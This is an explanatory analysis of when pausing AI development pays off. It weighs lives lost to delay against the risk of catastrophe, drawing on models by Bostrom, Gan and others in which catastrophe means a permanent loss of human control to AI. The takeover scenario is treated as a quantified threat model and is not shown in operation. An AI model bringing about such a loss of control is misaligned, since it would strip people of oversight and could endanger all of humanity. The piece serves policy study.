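In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied when to adopt a new technology. As Jones summarises their result, delaying adoption can be best when a technology has large benefits and large harms, if the harms are irreversible.

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth $100, and a 10% chance of causing $500 of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $40 on average. Waiting a year to find out whether it is safe reduces the benefit to $90, but people can then refuse a dangerous technology, so waiting is worth $81 on average. If people could instead stop using a harmful technology after losing only $50, adopting it now would be worth $85 on average, more than waiting.

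The example assumes that a year of waiting shows whether the technology is safe. If nobody learns anything during the pause, it only postpones the same risk. Where using the technology provides the evidence, the argument also supports gradual use over a complete stop. The training cap would allow such use.

### When delay costs lives

The break-even formula counts only the money a pause would cost, but delay can also lead to more deaths if AI would have saved lives. This is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for moving fairly quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

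In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence is safe, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because the model assumes such a large gain in lifespan, and it would fall to 33% if people gained only 20 years.

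Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
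| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

With a 3% discount rate, the 8 months become 2.6 years.

Bostrom's model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. With the actual death rate for people alive today, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about ten years instead of eight months.

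With a 5% risk, a delay can still lead to more deaths than it prevents. A year's wait that removed a tenth of the risk would lower everyone's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points. If superintelligence ended nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, the wait would also raise that chance by 0.75 points. In practice it could not work that quickly, because treatments have to go through trials and reach people around the world.

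If there is a one-in-ten chance that the delayed models would have ended most deaths, a year's delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by about 0.075 percentage points. That increase outweighs the training cap's entire economic cost in the substantial scenario.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's analysis for considering only people alive today, when Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and leaves the other perspective for later work, but Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for which question they choose to answer first. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority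 of the world's population.

Counting future generations changes the answer a great deal, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. The danger of waiting becomes the chance that something other than AI causes extinction in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) balances that chance against the yearly improvement in AI safety. If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk is a little under 1%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks, and to increase it otherwise.

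Bostrom and Häggström disagree less about a short pause than about a long one. Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after the first system capable of superintelligent work exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system. Under many assumptions, a pause of months or a few years at that stage is worthwhile. None of the three example pauses happens at that stage.

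### Whether a pause makes AI safer

Everything so far assumes that a pause reduces the risk, but whether it does depends on what people do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides a growing stock of chips among serving customers, making its AI more capable and researching safety. The model covers the 18 months between the arrival of AI that fully automates software engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The catastrophe it considers is a permanent loss of human control.

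Running a dangerous model adds risk every month. Building a stronger model adds risk with each advance. A pause stops the advances, but the company is still running its current model. Safety research reduces both kinds of risk for every later model. The net benefit of pausing for a month is:

m × A − w

Here m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current model. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is 1.386 on the scale Gan uses for adding up danger. At the start of the period m is about 0.086 and w is 0.00235, so a month's pause removes 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, on that scale. A year's pause at that point cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

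The 40% is an input to the model, so it is not evidence that pausing works. Gan chose m to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of what careful regulation could achieve, and nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. The useful result is that a pause at the start of the period would still reduce risk with a much lower m, as long as a month of safety research removed more than about 0.17% of later danger, a fiftieth of Gan's value.

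Breaking even takes more than that, because the pause also costs money. The table shows how productive safety research must be, as a percentage of Gan's value, for a one-year delay at the start of the period to repay the training cap's cost. It uses the highest cost in each scenario and assumes that losing control of AI would kill everyone.

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
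|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 89% | cannot break even |

Bostrom and others think it is far from certain that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If half of humanity survived on average, the required cut in the chance of catastrophe would double. The table also leaves out people whom better medicine would have saved.

Even the company delay could pass this test. With a 5% risk and Gan's value of m, a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points. The company delay would probably set progress back nine to 13 days, which would lower the chance by 0.12 to 0.18 points. In the substantial scenario, it needs to lower the chance by 0.002 points to pass. This assumes that safety research continues during those days and that the delay comes at the start of Gan's period.

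### When a pause only adds exposure

A pause late in Gan's 18-month period does more harm than good. After about month 16, the current model is already dangerous to run, and too little development remains to benefit from new safety knowledge.

During a pause, an AI company learns 2.16 times as fast as usual if it moves its chips from capability research to safety research, but half as fast as usual if it uses all its chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would use all the chips to serve customers, so it would improve safety much less.

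If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because an AI company spends longer running each dangerous model. Gan tested a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and found that, in this case, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company use 21-month-old models for its AI research raises the chance by 16.8 points.

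Researchers may also learn more from stronger models, as Bostrom expects, which favours a later pause. But Gan found that waiting is not worthwhile if the only change is that safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete in that time, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to about month nine.

### How growing compute changes the answer

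A company that pauses while its stock of chips keeps growing can move faster afterwards. In Gan's model, a pause can therefore reduce risk even if nobody learns anything. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total danger during the wait but removes 0.201 later, because the company spends less time running each of the more dangerous models. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the wait adds more danger than the faster progress removes.

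This result assumes that crossing a given range of capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster progress is more dangerous, a pause could increase the risk. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both warn of an overhang, in which unused chips and ideas cause a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends.

The catch-up that reduces the economic cost of a pause could therefore also make its end more dangerous. Regulators could limit the speed of progress after the training cap, but Peter McCluskey's model of share prices suggests these limits would account for most of the lost value.

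Gan also describes a safer way to use the extra chips, in which a company spends a year using all its compute for safety research and then follows its original path a year late. Compute would have quadrupled by then, so capability research would need an eighth of the chips instead of half, and safety research could use the rest. If safety research were 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. If the central estimate is right, 7.5 months of safety research would also leave a risk of 8%, and customers would lose 4.1% of that value.

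The construction moratorium does little to encourage this. It limits chips but lets companies decide how to use them, and in Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on safety research. A company short of chips might cut safety research to keep serving customers and training its next model. It would then take longer to reach each new model and learn less about safety on the way.

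All of these results describe one company that follows the rules, and Gan represents the company's rivals only by a limit on how late the company may be.

### Whether a recession would add to the danger

Bostrom lists a recession among the ways a pause could backfire. If people expect to get poorer, they may see the world as a fight over limited resources, which makes conflict more likely. He gives no estimate of how much more likely.

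The construction moratorium would cost an estimated 1.3% to 1.8% or so of GDP in its first year, a third to a half of what Americans gave up during Covid. Suppose it cut the chance that AI would kill everyone by 0.5 percentage points. The recession would cancel that gain only if it added five points to the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity, which seems a lot for a downturn of that size. But if the moratorium reduced the AI risk by only 0.01 points, adding 0.1 points to the chance of such a war would be enough.

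The company delay is too small to cause a recession, but the training cap could cause one if share prices fell by a quarter or more and households quickly cut their spending. Governments could reduce this danger by announcing a pause early and phasing it in, so that the losses come gradually.
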